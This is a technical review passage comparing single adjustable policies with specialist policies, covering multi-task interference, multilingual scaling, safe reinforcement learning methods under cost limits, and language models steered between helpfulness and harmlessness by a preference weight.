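Zhang and colleagues' shared agent also needed special components. When they gave STORM a vector identifying the game and trained it on all 26, it failed to learn effectively because a single world model had difficulty predicting games that look different and follow different rules. They fixed this by sharing some components only among games with similar gradients and sending each game through a few of 12 expert networks. A task looks the same and follows the same rules at every safety level, so this cause of failure should matter much less when one model is trained on several safety levels.

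However, specialized designs may matter less than network size. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, compared several multi-task designs on sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks. A plain network matched or beat each one when they widened it to the same number of parameters. Shrinking the critic, the network that predicts future reward, hurt performance substantially, while shrinking the part that chooses actions made little difference. For a conditioned policy, this suggests that learning how good each action is at each safety level may need more capacity than choosing the action.

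The best evidence of transfer comes from varying the number of tasks. Nauman and colleagues trained agents on three, six or nine humanoid tasks and compared them on the three that all the agents had learned. Agents trained on more tasks performed better, most clearly in the largest networks.

They also trained an agent to handle 85 objects, froze its network and gave it 29 new ones. For each new object, they used only 300 steps of experience to choose the best of the task vectors the agent had already learned, and the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time. A developer might similarly reach a new safety level by changing only the policy's input, if the behaviour is within the range the policy has learned.

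### Adding languages to a model

Multilingual models provide the most detailed measurements of how sharing a model affects each task. A model that covers more languages often predicts each one less well, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Adding languages raised the loss in each one, compared with a single-language model of the same size, but the increase was smaller in larger models.

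They describe the loss for one language with a formula that separates capacity from transfer:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training text in the language, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The fitted exponents are $\phi = 0.11$ and $\psi = -0.04$, so doubling the number of languages raises the capacity term by about 8% and lowers the data term by about 3%. Adding languages therefore lowers the loss on a language only if its data term is more than 2.75 times its capacity term. This fits earlier evidence that sharing helps most when each specialist has little data.

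The languages also have to be related. Longpre and colleagues trained two-language models and measured how much training they needed to match a single-language model in one of the languages. A transfer score of zero means the two-language model needed twice as much text in total, so the same amount in the target language. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same writing system and −0.39 for other pairs. Some languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other, but interference was more common than transfer even among pairs with the same writing system.

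*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) estimates how much of a model's capacity each language effectively receives by finding the size of the single-language model that would perform equally well. When a model that translates English into German and Chinese gave German 5% of the training weight, it performed as well in German as a German-only model with more than 15% as many parameters, over three times German's share of the training weight. For example, a shared model with a billion parameters would match a German-only model with more than 150 million.

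If a similar result held for a safety level with 5% of the training weight, the shared model would beat a specialist with 5% as many parameters. But a specialist as large as the shared model could still be much better. These estimates come from only two tasks, and both start from English text.

Extra capacity can remove most of the penalty. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, expanded models from 12 languages to 200 while keeping the amount of text per language fixed. Some of their models had 32 expert networks in each layer and used one per token, so they stored many more parameters than ordinary models but used about as many for each token. The expansion raised their loss on the original 12 languages by 83% less than it did in ordinary models. This suggests that capacity was the main problem, but experts also keep some gradients apart, because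 a token's gradient updates only the expert that processed it.

Dag and colleagues also found that many of the original languages were still worse off after an expansion, even when the average loss was restored. Here too, a good average can hide worse performance on individual tasks.

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports a larger drop in performance in a model that converts informal spelling to standard spelling. With 12 languages, performance was about 40% below its peak when the training data grew with the number of languages, and about 52% below when the total amount of data stayed fixed. The paper acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the effects of limited capacity, interference between languages, and less training on each language.

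In theory, the curse need not be so severe. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed to represent languages without loss of quality grows only with the logarithm of their number. The paper still finds a penalty in practice, which varies with the data, compute and evaluation method. Adding languages must eventually exceed a small model's capacity, but some of the observed loss probably comes from training.

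### Gradient surgery or fixed weights

Developers can use PCGrad or a similar method to reduce interference during training, but two comparisons suggest that they seldom need to. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding up the task losses, with standard regularization and stabilization techniques, worked as well as complex multi-task methods or better in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) ran large experiments on language and vision tasks and likewise found that such methods did not improve on ordinary training with a weighted average of losses.

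Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of the specialized methods work partly as regularization, which would explain why they beat poorly regularized baselines. Interference between tasks can still be harmful, but gradient surgery does not seem to reduce the harm more than careful ordinary training does.

More recent work on language models again reports gains from correcting gradients. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) rescales the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness and gets the best balance between the two in its experiments. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reduces gradient conflicts while respecting the user's weights, and gets better trade-offs on safety than earlier methods without a reward model. Given the 2022 findings, however, fixed weights might do as well if they were tuned equally carefully.

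Fixed weights can also miss parts of the Pareto front. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* proves this for under-parameterized linear networks, which have too few hidden units to fit all the tasks. The table shows the losses of three possible networks in the paper's example with one hidden unit.

| Network | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Loss on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
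| B | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

B is the best choice for a developer who wants the worst of the three losses to be as low as possible, but no fixed weights give B the lowest weighted loss. Network A has a lower weighted loss than B whenever tasks 2 and 3 together have less than 87% of the weight, and C has a lower one whenever they have more than 61%. At least one of these conditions always holds.

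Missing B may not matter for a policy, though, because using A for 90% of episodes and C for the other 10% gives expected losses of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.71, all lower than B's. A conditioned policy trained at both weightings could do this if its input is chosen at random before each episode.

Large networks can avoid the problem. The same paper proves that, for $n$ training examples and $k$ tasks, a two-layer network with $nk$ hidden units can reach zero training loss on every task. The Pareto front is then a single point, and any positive weights lead to it. For 32,000 examples and five tasks, $nk$ is 160,000 hidden units, though a smaller network may be enough.

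This result covers training loss, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour on new inputs. It also relies on each task having its own output, but helpfulness and harmlessness at one safety level are measured on the same response. No amount of capacity can make a response that gives out a private address both fully helpful and harmless. A larger network can serve several safety levels with a smaller drop in performance, but the trade-off within each level remains.

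The type of training also affects interference between tasks. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to copy example answers, with reinforcement learning on groups of the model's own answers. The reinforcement learning method weights each answer's gradient by that answer's reward minus the group's average reward. These weights sum to zero, so any component the gradients all share cancels out.

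For example, if two answers have gradients of $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ and weights of 1 and −1, their weighted sum is $(0, 2)$. Copying the first answer would use its whole gradient, most of which is unrelated to why it was better. The paper measured much less interference between tasks in reinforcement learning. Karouzos and Aletras train their conditioned model on groups of answers in this way, so it may suffer less interference than a model that learns from labelled examples.

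In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), one language model trained on four reasoning tasks outperformed the specialist for each task. It learned from both those specialists and its own checked answers, so training on several tasks at once was not its only advantage.

### From separate tasks to safety levels

Training one model on several safety levels of the same task should help more than training it on different tasks usually does. Nauman and colleagues found that tasks using the same robot body usually helped each other, while mixing different bodies sometimes brought no benefit. Two safety levels of one task have even more in common, and the best action differs between them only for some inputs.

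In one example from *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a language model asked for a senator's home address gave an answer that scored 10.09 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness but 45.38 points lower on harmlessness. If we weight these scores directly, refusing is better whenever harmlessness has more than 18% of the weight.

In another example, a user asks for help with a phishing website. Offering legitimate alternatives scored 16.87 points higher than a bare refusal on helpfulness and 6.19 points lower on harmlessness, so the bare refusal is better only when the weight on harmlessness is above 73%. For both this request and the previous one, the best response is therefore the same at weights of 30% and 60%. A conditioned policy has to treat a request differently at two weights only if the best response to that request changes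 between them.

On those requests, a model receives contradictory training if its input doesn't specify the safety level. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured the effect in small reward models, which score responses for use in training. They trained some models on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both, with no input to indicate which goal applied. Of the judgments that at least one single-goal model got right, the mixed models also got right an average of 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests.

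This standard is demanding because the two specialists get credit for each other's strengths. Average accuracy across the 17 helpfulness tests was 51.3% for the helpfulness specialists and 50.3% for the mixed models. The mixed models lost much more on some safety tests. On one set of requests that a model should not answer, the harmlessness specialists were right 88.7% of the time, but the mixed models kept only 33% of the specialists' correct judgments.

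Tanwar and Atanasova found that nearly half of the neurons associated with each goal were also associated with the other. When they copied these neurons' activity into a mixed model, activity from one specialist moved the model in the opposite direction to activity from the other. This looks like strong evidence of interference, but it may not apply to a conditioned model, which has an input that could separate the goals.

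A small invented example shows how much that input can help. Suppose a policy refuses a borderline request with probability $\sigma(b + cs)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The level $s$ is 1 when the policy should refuse and −1 when it should answer, and $b$ and $c$ both start at zero. If the policy has only $b$, training at the two levels changes $b$ by equal and opposite amounts, so the policy keeps refusing half the time.

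With both parameters, training at the strict level pushes $(b, c)$ in the direction $(1, 1)$, and training at the permissive level pushes it in the direction $(-1, 1)$. These directions are perpendicular, so the gradients no longer conflict. The pushes on $b$ cancel and those on $c$ add up, so the policy learns to refuse at the strict level and answer at the permissive level.

The conflict returns if the levels are close together. With $s = 0.1$ and $s = -0.1$, the directions are $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, 0.1)$, which are almost opposite, and the combined push on $c$ is a tenth as strong. To act correctly 90% of the time at both levels, the policy needs $c = 22$ instead of 2.2. Giving each level its own perpendicular vector would reduce the conflict, which may be why Wang and colleagues got better results when they encoded their weights this way. But training would then do less to make the policy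 behave sensibly at levels between the ones it trained on.

Training on neighbouring safety levels together helps each one on most requests. The levels conflict most sharply on the few requests where they require different actions. An average over ordinary prompts could easily miss the resulting loss, so a developer should also measure the gap between the steerable model and the specialists on those few requests.

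## Whether one policy keeps to the cost limit it is given: experiments in control

Simulated robots and cars test an adjustable safety level most directly, because the simulator counts every collision and broken speed limit. Some of the policies below learned online, by practising in the simulator, and others learned offline, from recorded episodes only, which suits tasks where practice would be dangerous.

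### Training at three limits and testing at thirteen

Yao and colleagues train online, with a method called constraint-conditioned policy optimization (CCPO). It starts by collecting data with policies that run at a few fixed limits. From this data it trains two critics, one for future reward and one for future cost. Each critic keeps the situation and the limit $d$ apart and multiplies them only at the end:

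$$Q(\text{state}, \text{action} \mid d) = \psi(\text{state}, \text{action}) \cdot z(d)$$

Here $\psi$ is a list of $M$ features of the state and action, and $z(d)$ is a list of $M$ weights that depend only on the limit. This lets a critic make predictions for limits where nobody collected data. Suppose braking late leads to a future cost of 5 at a limit of 20 and 9 at a limit of 40. If $z(d)$ changes linearly with the limit, the critic predicts 7 at a limit of 30.

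CCPO then solves a separate problem for each of many limits. It looks for the action probabilities with the highest predicted reward, among those that keep the predicted cost within $d$ and stay close to the current policy. The problem is convex, so it has no false optima to get stuck in, and its solution has a known form:

$$q_d(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid d)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r - \lambda_d\, Q_c}{\eta_d}\right)$$

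$Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the two critics' predictions. The multiplier $\lambda_d$ has the same role as in the Lagrangian, but CCPO computes a new one for every limit. The number $\eta_d$ controls how far the policy may move in one update.

Finally, CCPO trains a single network to imitate all these solutions, with the limit as an input. This is ordinary supervised learning.

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy's expected cost can exceed its limit. If the $N$ training limits divide the range evenly, then with a chosen level of confidence

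$$J_C(\pi_d) - d \le \frac{u\,B(p)}{N^{\beta(p)}}\;\sigma K \sqrt{M}$$

The proof approximates each weight in $z(d)$ by a polynomial of degree $p$, and $\sigma$ measures the remaining error. $K$ caps the size of the features, $u$ depends on the confidence level, and $B$ and $\beta$ depend only on $p$. Training on more limits tightens the bound. The bound assumes that the critics split into the two factors and that a single $\sigma$ describes the error over the whole range of limits. If costs change fastest near zero, as in the earlier $\sqrt{s}$ example, the error could be much larger at strict limits than elsewhere.

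Yao and colleagues trained CCPO on data collected at limits of 20, 40 and 60, and tested it at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. They compared it with two simpler approaches. One appends the limit to the policy's input and trains with a standard Lagrangian algorithm. The other trains a specialist at each of the three limits and mixes the actions of the nearest two. For a limit of 30, it averages the actions of the specialists for 20 and 40. For a limit of 10, it takes 1.5 times the action of the specialist for 20 and subtracts half the action of the specialist for 40.

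The table shows the average violation, with the average reward in brackets.

| Task | CCPO | Limit appended (SAC) | Mixed specialists (PPO) | Mixed specialists (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.6 (711) | 5.3 (774) | 3.1 (638) | 4.5 (699) |
| Car-Circle | 1.6 (406) | 12.2 (332) | 9.1 (440) | 7.8 (461) |
| Drone-Circle | 0.3 (631) | 13.2 (694) | 0.5 (393) | 6.6 (381) |
| Drone-Run | 0.2 (459) | 8.7 (356) | 9.5 (399) | 48.0 (462) |
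| Ant-Run | 3.1 (661) | 8.5 (616) | 5.2 (636) | 0.2 (630) |

Appending the limit to the policy's input worked badly on every task, although the policy had all the information it needed. A second version, built on a different algorithm, did even worse on four of the five tasks. So a conditioned policy can fail even when its input specifies the right behaviour.

The specialists did better than CCPO on Ant-Run, where a four-legged robot has to run between two boundaries without going too fast. With TRPO, one of the two training algorithms, the specialists' violation was 0.2 and CCPO's was 3.1, though the specialists earned about 5% less reward.

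But the comparison is limited evidence about specialists, because they were at a limit they had trained for in only three of the thirteen tests. The table therefore mostly measures how well their actions mix. Mixing can fail even when both policies are good. For example, if one policy steers a drone left of an obstacle and the other steers it right, the average steers it into the obstacle. The specialists also used different algorithms from CCPO. With only one limit, CCPO's policy training reduces to an existing algorithm called CVPO, so testing CVPO specialists at their own limits would have given a cleaner measurement of the gap between one adjustable policy and many specialists.

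Yao and colleagues doubled the number of TRPO specialists to six. This lowered the average violation over four tasks from 16.7 to 12.5, still far above CCPO's 0.7. The four tasks did not include Ant-Run.

Most of CCPO's safety came from its critics. Removing the factored critics raised the violation on Drone-Circle from 0.3 to 8.7, while replacing the policy training raised it only to 2.4. This agrees with McLean and colleagues' finding that multi-task agents need more capacity for judging actions than for choosing them.

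### Asking for a cost and getting it

The remaining experiments are offline and use DSRL, a public benchmark with 38 tasks in three groups: SafetyGym (navigation, and running under a speed limit), BulletGym (small robots that run or circle) and MetaDrive (driving in traffic). Papers report cost as a multiple of the limit, so a value above 1 means the policy exceeded the limit. They scale reward so that the worst episode in the recorded data scores 0 and the best scores 1.

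The constrained decision transformer (CDT), which Liu, Guo and colleagues published in 2023, treats control as a prediction problem. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict each recorded action from the last few steps of the episode, the reward still to be earned and the cost still to be incurred. To use it, a developer enters the totals they want, such as a reward of 500 and a cost of 20. If the policy then has a collision with a cost of 3, the program lowers the remaining cost to 17.

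Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what such a policy does with unlimited data. If $b(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in the recordings, the trained policy chooses it with probability

$$\pi(a) = b(a)\,\frac{P(\text{requested totals} \mid a)}{P(\text{requested totals})}$$

For example, suppose the recorded drivers overtook 20% of the time and waited the other 80%, and the requested totals followed in 5% of the episodes where they overtook and 10% of those where they waited. The policy then overtakes with probability $0.01/0.09$, or 11%.

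This rule treats the cost limit as a target, although it is only a maximum. It also doesn't distinguish safe driving from luck, so if reckless drivers sometimes had low-cost episodes by chance, the policy learns to imitate them when someone requests a low cost.

The theorem in the paper measures how much luck matters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from what the state and action would normally produce, $H$ the number of steps, and $\alpha$ the smallest probability, over starting states, that a recorded episode has exactly the requested totals. Then the gap between the requested and actual totals is at most

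$$C\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

for some constant $C$. If one episode in ten has the requested totals, the bracket is 12. If one in a thousand does, it is 1,002. A request for high reward and low cost together is usually the rare kind, so the bound is weakest exactly where a developer would most like to use it.

In a fully predictable environment, $\varepsilon$ and the bound are both zero, however rare the data. With some randomness, the bound soon becomes too loose to use. For 200 steps, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $C = 1$, it drops below 200, the most reward an episode can contain, only if fewer than one step in 20,000 has an unexpected outcome. As printed, the inequality for cost limits how far the cost can fall below the request, but safety needs a limit on how far the cost can exceed the request. The proof uses the absolute difference, so it should cover overshoot too.

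Bai and colleagues' method, RCDT, changes the training to make up for rare data. It gives more weight to episodes with high reward and low cost, uses a reward critic to push the policy towards better actions, and uses a cost critic to add a penalty that grows while the predicted cost is above a reference level. This level is 10 in every experiment. The user's requested cost remains an input, so the penalty makes the policy more cautious at every limit.

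RCDT's average cost was lower than CDT's in all three groups of tasks, and its reward was higher. In MetaDrive, CDT's cost was 0.95 of the limit and its reward was 0.40, while RCDT's cost was 0.71 of the limit and its reward was 0.69. In another test, Bai and colleagues deleted up to 40% of the recordings, starting with those that had the highest rewards. RCDT stayed within the limit on all five running tasks but lost more than a third of its reward on two of them.

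### Switching between a bold policy and a cautious one

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rely on a few trained policies instead. Their method, CAPS, trains one policy only to earn reward and another only to avoid cost. Neither receives the limit. Instead, a program applies the limit at every step:

1. Filter: each policy proposes an action. The program keeps the proposals for which the cost so far plus the predicted future cost is within the limit.
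2. Select: among these, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If none is left, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose the limit is 20, the cost so far is 12, and the bold policy proposes a shortcut with a predicted future cost of 6. The total is 18, so the program accepts the shortcut. Later in the episode, when the cost has reached 17, the same shortcut would bring the total to 23, so the cautious policy takes over.

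The cost prediction assumes that the cautious policy will take every step after the current one. Chemingui and colleagues also tried predicting each policy's own future cost. These estimates exceeded the limit so often that the program nearly always chose the lowest-cost action and earned little reward.

CAPS has a guarantee if the cost predictions are perfect. For an episode of $H$ steps,

$$\text{expected cost} \le \max\{d,\ \text{lowest achievable cost}\} + H v$$

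where $v$ measures how much depends on chance. It is the largest difference, after any single action, between the lowest achievable future costs of the states that could come next. In a predictable environment $v$ is zero and the policy meets any achievable limit. But many navigation episodes last 1,000 steps, so even $v = 0.02$ would allow an extra cost of 20, as much as the limit in the example.

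Two policies were enough for CAPS. Adding policies trained on mixtures of reward and cost made little difference. With IQL, one of the two training algorithms, CAPS was safe on 34 of 38 tasks with two policies, 35 with four and 32 with eight. Switching between the two policies at every step already gives a wide range of behaviour, and it avoids the in-between actions that caused problems for the mixed specialists.

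The two policies normally share most of their network and have separate output layers. Chemingui and colleagues also trained them separately, which is a small, well-controlled test of the effect of sharing.

| Training algorithm | Safe tasks, shared | Safe tasks, separate | Reward on SafetyGym, shared | Reward on SafetyGym, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34 | 33 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| SAC+BC | 30 | 33 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

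With IQL, sharing one policy made little difference. With SAC+BC, the shared policy was safe on three fewer tasks than the separate policies, but the separate policies were often safe because they did almost nothing. IQL trains its critics only on recorded actions, so the critics are the same whether the policies are shared or separate. In SAC+BC, the policies' own actions affect the critics, and Chemingui and colleagues say this is why separate training did poorly.

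### Giving the policy its remaining budget

CAPS applies the cost limit outside the policies, whereas Brahmanage and Kumar's method, BCRL, gives the limit to the policy as a budget that changes during the episode. BCRL first learns the lowest future cost achievable from each state, $V^*$, and after each action, $Q^*$. An action is permissible if its $Q^*$ is within the remaining budget.

The obvious way to update the budget is to subtract each cost as it occurs. This breaks down when chance plays a part. Suppose the budget is 14, and an action costs nothing now but leads with equal probability to a state where the best possible future cost is 15 or to one where it is 9. The average is 12, so the action is permissible. But in the worse state the remaining budget of 14 is less than 15, and no permissible action exists. BCRL uses a different rule:

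$$\text{new budget} = V^*(\text{next state}) + \frac{\text{budget} - Q^*(\text{state}, \text{action})}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later steps. Without discounting, the slack in the example is $14 - 12 = 2$, so the new budget is 17 in the worse state and 11 in the better one. The average is still 14, and both states have a permissible action.

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a policy which takes only permissible actions keeps its expected cost within the limit, if $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are exact and the limit is achievable. They do not prove that every episode stays within the limit. In the example, an unlucky episode gets a budget of 17 when the user asked for 14, and lucky episodes make up for the difference.

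During training, BCRL gives each recorded action a random budget, drawn uniformly between the action's $Q^*$ and the maximum. Each action therefore serves as an example only at budgets that would permit it, and every recording is usable. But small budgets are rare. If the action's $Q^*$ is 5 and the maximum is 100, only about 5% of the draws are below 10.

The budget rule can forbid some good policies, which may lower the reward. To measure this loss, BCRL was tested in a small grid world where a standard solver could compute the best possible policy for each limit. Experiments can rarely use this policy, which is the ideal specialist in the definition of the amortization gap. BCRL met the limit whenever that was possible. Its reward was slightly below the optimum when moves were very unreliable, and matched it as the randomness disappeared. BCRL was given the environment's rules, so the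 difference comes from the budget rule and not from errors in learning.

They also compared BCRL with the constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC), which Guo, Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. CCAC also adapts to the limit it is given, but first trains a generative model of the recorded data. On BulletGym it was safe on seven of eight tasks and earned more reward than BCRL on four of those seven. On SafetyGym its cost averaged 3.2 times the limit. On MetaDrive it was very safe, with an average cost of 0.07, but its reward was below zero.

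A test on ship traffic in the Singapore Strait also shows why safety should not be judged alone. In the busiest recorded situations, human captains came within 555 metres of another vessel 30% of the time. CCAC came that close only 11% of the time, but it never reached its destination. BCRL came that close 26% of the time and arrived on 88% of its trips, while CAPS did so 23% of the time and arrived on 73%. The other ships in the test followed their recorded routes and could not react.

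### Average limits

Most of these papers run each policy at three cost limits: 10, 20 and 40 for BulletGym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGym. They divide each cost by its limit and average the three results. A policy counts as safe on a task if this average is at most 1.

By this standard, CAPS with IQL was safe on 34 of 38 tasks. Every competitor except CDT had a separate policy for each limit. Chemingui and colleagues name CDT as the runner-up with 19 safe tasks, but their results table shows 18 for CDT and 20 for CPQ, a specialist method. CPQ's safety is worth little, because it earned a reward of 0.03 or less on 14 of those 20 tasks, including all nine driving tasks. CAPS earned similarly low rewards on four of its 34 safe tasks.

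These specialists were weak, so beating them proves little. Bai and colleagues included stronger ones, TraC and FISOR. TraC sorts the recorded episodes into desirable and undesirable, and learns to imitate only the desirable ones. FISOR looks for the largest set of states in which a policy can stay safe. The table compares their results with those of the adjustable methods on the 34 tasks that all three papers cover.

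| Method | Training | Safe tasks of 34 | Reward, BulletGym | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraC | one policy per limit | 30 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| FISOR | one policy per limit | 28 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| CAPS | adjustable | 30 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| RCDT | adjustable | 29 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| BCRL | adjustable | 34 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The best adjustable methods are about as safe as the best specialists and get as much reward or more. RCDT and TraC are the fairest to compare because they come from the same paper. Both were safe on 27 tasks, and RCDT got more reward on 25 of them. But RCDT had one of its settings tuned separately for each task.

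Small differences in the number of safe tasks mean little, because CDT was safe on 18 of these 34 tasks in Chemingui and colleagues' tests and on 23 in Bai and colleagues', with the same recordings and limits. The methods in the table also use different learning algorithms, so the table can't isolate the effect of conditioning. It does show that a developer who needs to meet several limits on average doesn't have to give up safety to do so with one system.

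### Strict limits

An average over three limits can hide a failure at the strictest one. Suppose a policy has costs of 15, 18 and 20 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. These costs are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5 times their limits. The average is 0.97, so the policy counts as safe, although it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

Chemingui and colleagues also report results one limit at a time, and the number of safe tasks falls sharply at the strict end.

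| Limit (BulletGym and MetaDrive / SafetyGym) | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 / 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 15 / 30 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 / 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 / 60 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 40 / 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

CAPS with IQL passed the standard test on 34 tasks. At the strictest limits in that test, 10 and 20, it was safe on 28 tasks, so it was unsafe on at least six of the tasks it had passed. When those limits were halved, it failed on more tasks than it passed. Chemingui and colleagues point out that the benchmark was built for looser limits.

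On some tasks the limit barely affects what the policy does. Multiplying the reported ratios by the limits gives the actual costs:

| Task | CAPS at limits 10, 30, 60 | CDT at limits 10, 30, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 13, 22, 38 | 6, 23, 55 |
| PointGoal1 | 15, 23, 30 | 32, 39, 37 |
| CarGoal2 | 25, 23, 27 | 70, 66, 86 |
| CarPush2 | 22, 26, 22 | 61, 63, 73 |

On PointCircle1, both policies incur more cost as the limit rises, and CDT follows the limit closely. On CarGoal2, CAPS incurs a cost of about 25 whatever the limit, so it counts as safe at limits of 30 and 60 without adjusting to them. Relabelling the inputs can correct a constant offset, but it would not help here because none of the three settings brings the cost close to 10.

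The cautious policy is part of the reason. CAPS can only choose between the actions its two policies propose, so it is unlikely to be much safer than the cautious one. When Chemingui and colleagues ran the cautious IQL policy alone, its cost exceeded the 5 / 10 limit on 16 of the 38 tasks. On DroneRun its cost was 72, higher than the bold policy's 32.

With IQL, sharing does not appear to cause the violations, because the separately trained cautious policy, which only had to avoid cost, broke the same limit on 19 tasks. With SAC+BC, however, the shared cautious policy broke it on 17 tasks and the separate one on only four. On CarCircle2, the shared policy had a cost of 176 and the separate one had none. Sharing had pulled the cautious policy towards the bold one, which raised its reward but made it less safe. The number of tasks passed on average (30 against 33) gives little indication of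 how large this interference is at the strict end.

A developer who needs a strict safety level could keep the shared model for ordinary limits and train a separate cautious policy as a fallback. But on most tasks the separate SAC+BC policy also earned very little reward, so using the fallback would mean giving up a lot of reward.

All of these limits apply to expected cost. Yao and colleagues define violation on the cost of a single episode, which is a harder test. A policy that alternates between episode costs of 10 and 30 meets an average limit of 20, but its average violation by their formula is 5.

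### Limits that training did not include

CCPO's average violation was similar at new limits and across all limits. On Drone-Circle it was 0.47 at new limits and 0.32 across all limits, and on Ant-Run it was 3.3 and 3.1. The policies with the limit simply appended also did badly at new limits, but Yao and colleagues report unstable results even at the limits used in training, so generalization was not their main problem.

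These averages combine limits between the training values, such as 30, with limits outside them, such as 10. The offline results suggest that this difference affects safety. At the intermediate limits of 15 / 30 and 30 / 60, which are not part of the standard test, CDT was safe on 19 and 22 tasks, in line with the neighbouring limits. At 5 / 10, below the standard range, it was safe on only 11. CDT also needs a reward target for every limit. Its developers gave no rule for choosing one, so Chemingui and colleagues had to extrapolate the targets, which may have caused some of the failures.

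A limit of 5 is both new and strict, so CDT's results can't separate the effect of newness from that of strictness. CAPS trains without any limit, so all limits are equally new to it, yet it still went from 28 safe tasks to 18 when the limits were halved. Strictness alone can therefore cause a drop of this size, and adding strict limits to the training range would not necessarily prevent it. The recordings also have to show how to do the task at such a low cost.

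## Whether steerable language models match specialists on helpfulness and harmlessness

Studies of language models usually express the safety level as a preference weight rather than a limit that a model could violate. Researchers therefore compare average helpfulness and harmlessness scores from scoring models trained on human judgments.

### How the weight enters the model

Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on harmlessness. The simplest method is to write both weights into the prompt, for example by ending it with a line that gives helpfulness a priority of 0.3 and harmlessness 0.7. This adds no parameters, but the model has to learn how the numbers should affect its answers.

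Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the weight inside a low-rank adapter. They write the adapter's correction to each layer as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength:

$$W(w) = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^\top + c\,\big(w\,p_1q_1^\top + (1-w)\,p_2q_2^\top\big)$$

Training keeps the base model $W_0$ frozen and adjusts everything else. The patterns with strengths $\sigma_j$ are the same for every user, and the user's weight sets the strengths of the last two patterns.

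Other methods give each goal a whole adapter and mix the two:

$$W(w) = W_0 + c\,\big(w\,B_1A_1 + (1-w)\,B_2A_2\big)$$

This is also how a developer would merge two specialists' adapters, except that these adapters are already mixed during training, so they learn to work together.

In both formulas, the layer's parameters move along a straight line as $w$ goes from 0 to 1. Specialists don't have this restriction, and the best parameters for five different weights need not lie on one line. As with merged models, the behaviour can still change nonlinearly with $w$, so the restriction is milder than in the earlier $\sqrt{s}$ example, where the risk policy itself was a straight line.

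Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea can recover the whole Pareto front, but they assume that the adapted model can reach the best possible score at every weighting of the objectives, which means assuming there is no capacity loss. To support this assumption, they report that a rank-4 adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model. That result shows that a single objective needs little capacity, but it doesn't establish how much is needed to cover a whole range of weightings.

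### Comparisons from 2024

In *Conditioned Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write summaries, rewarding factual consistency, similarity to a reference summary and overall quality. Their method, CLP, keeps one copy of some or all of the parameters for each reward and mixes the copies by weight during training.

In a test with three rewards, specialists trained on a single reward beat CLP when that reward had all the weight, with the same number of training steps per policy. CLP beat merged specialists at the weights in between, but a policy trained for one of those weights might have beaten both.

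Wang and colleagues also found that how well prompt conditioning works depends on model size and training length. A 60-million-parameter model gave nearly the same scores at every weight, while a 770-million-parameter model's scores varied much more. In another test, prompt conditioning took 60,000 training steps to become steerable, compared with 10,000 for CLP.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, put desired scores in the prompt instead of weights. They score every answer in a dataset, add the scores to its prompt and train the model to reproduce the answer. Few answers in the dataset score highly on both goals, so they then have the model generate more answers and continue training it on those that do well on at least one goal.

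The program converts a user's weights into target scores. With two goals, it requests the highest score for any goal with a weight of at least 0.5. A goal with a weight of 0.3 gets a target 60% of the way from the lowest score in the data to the highest.

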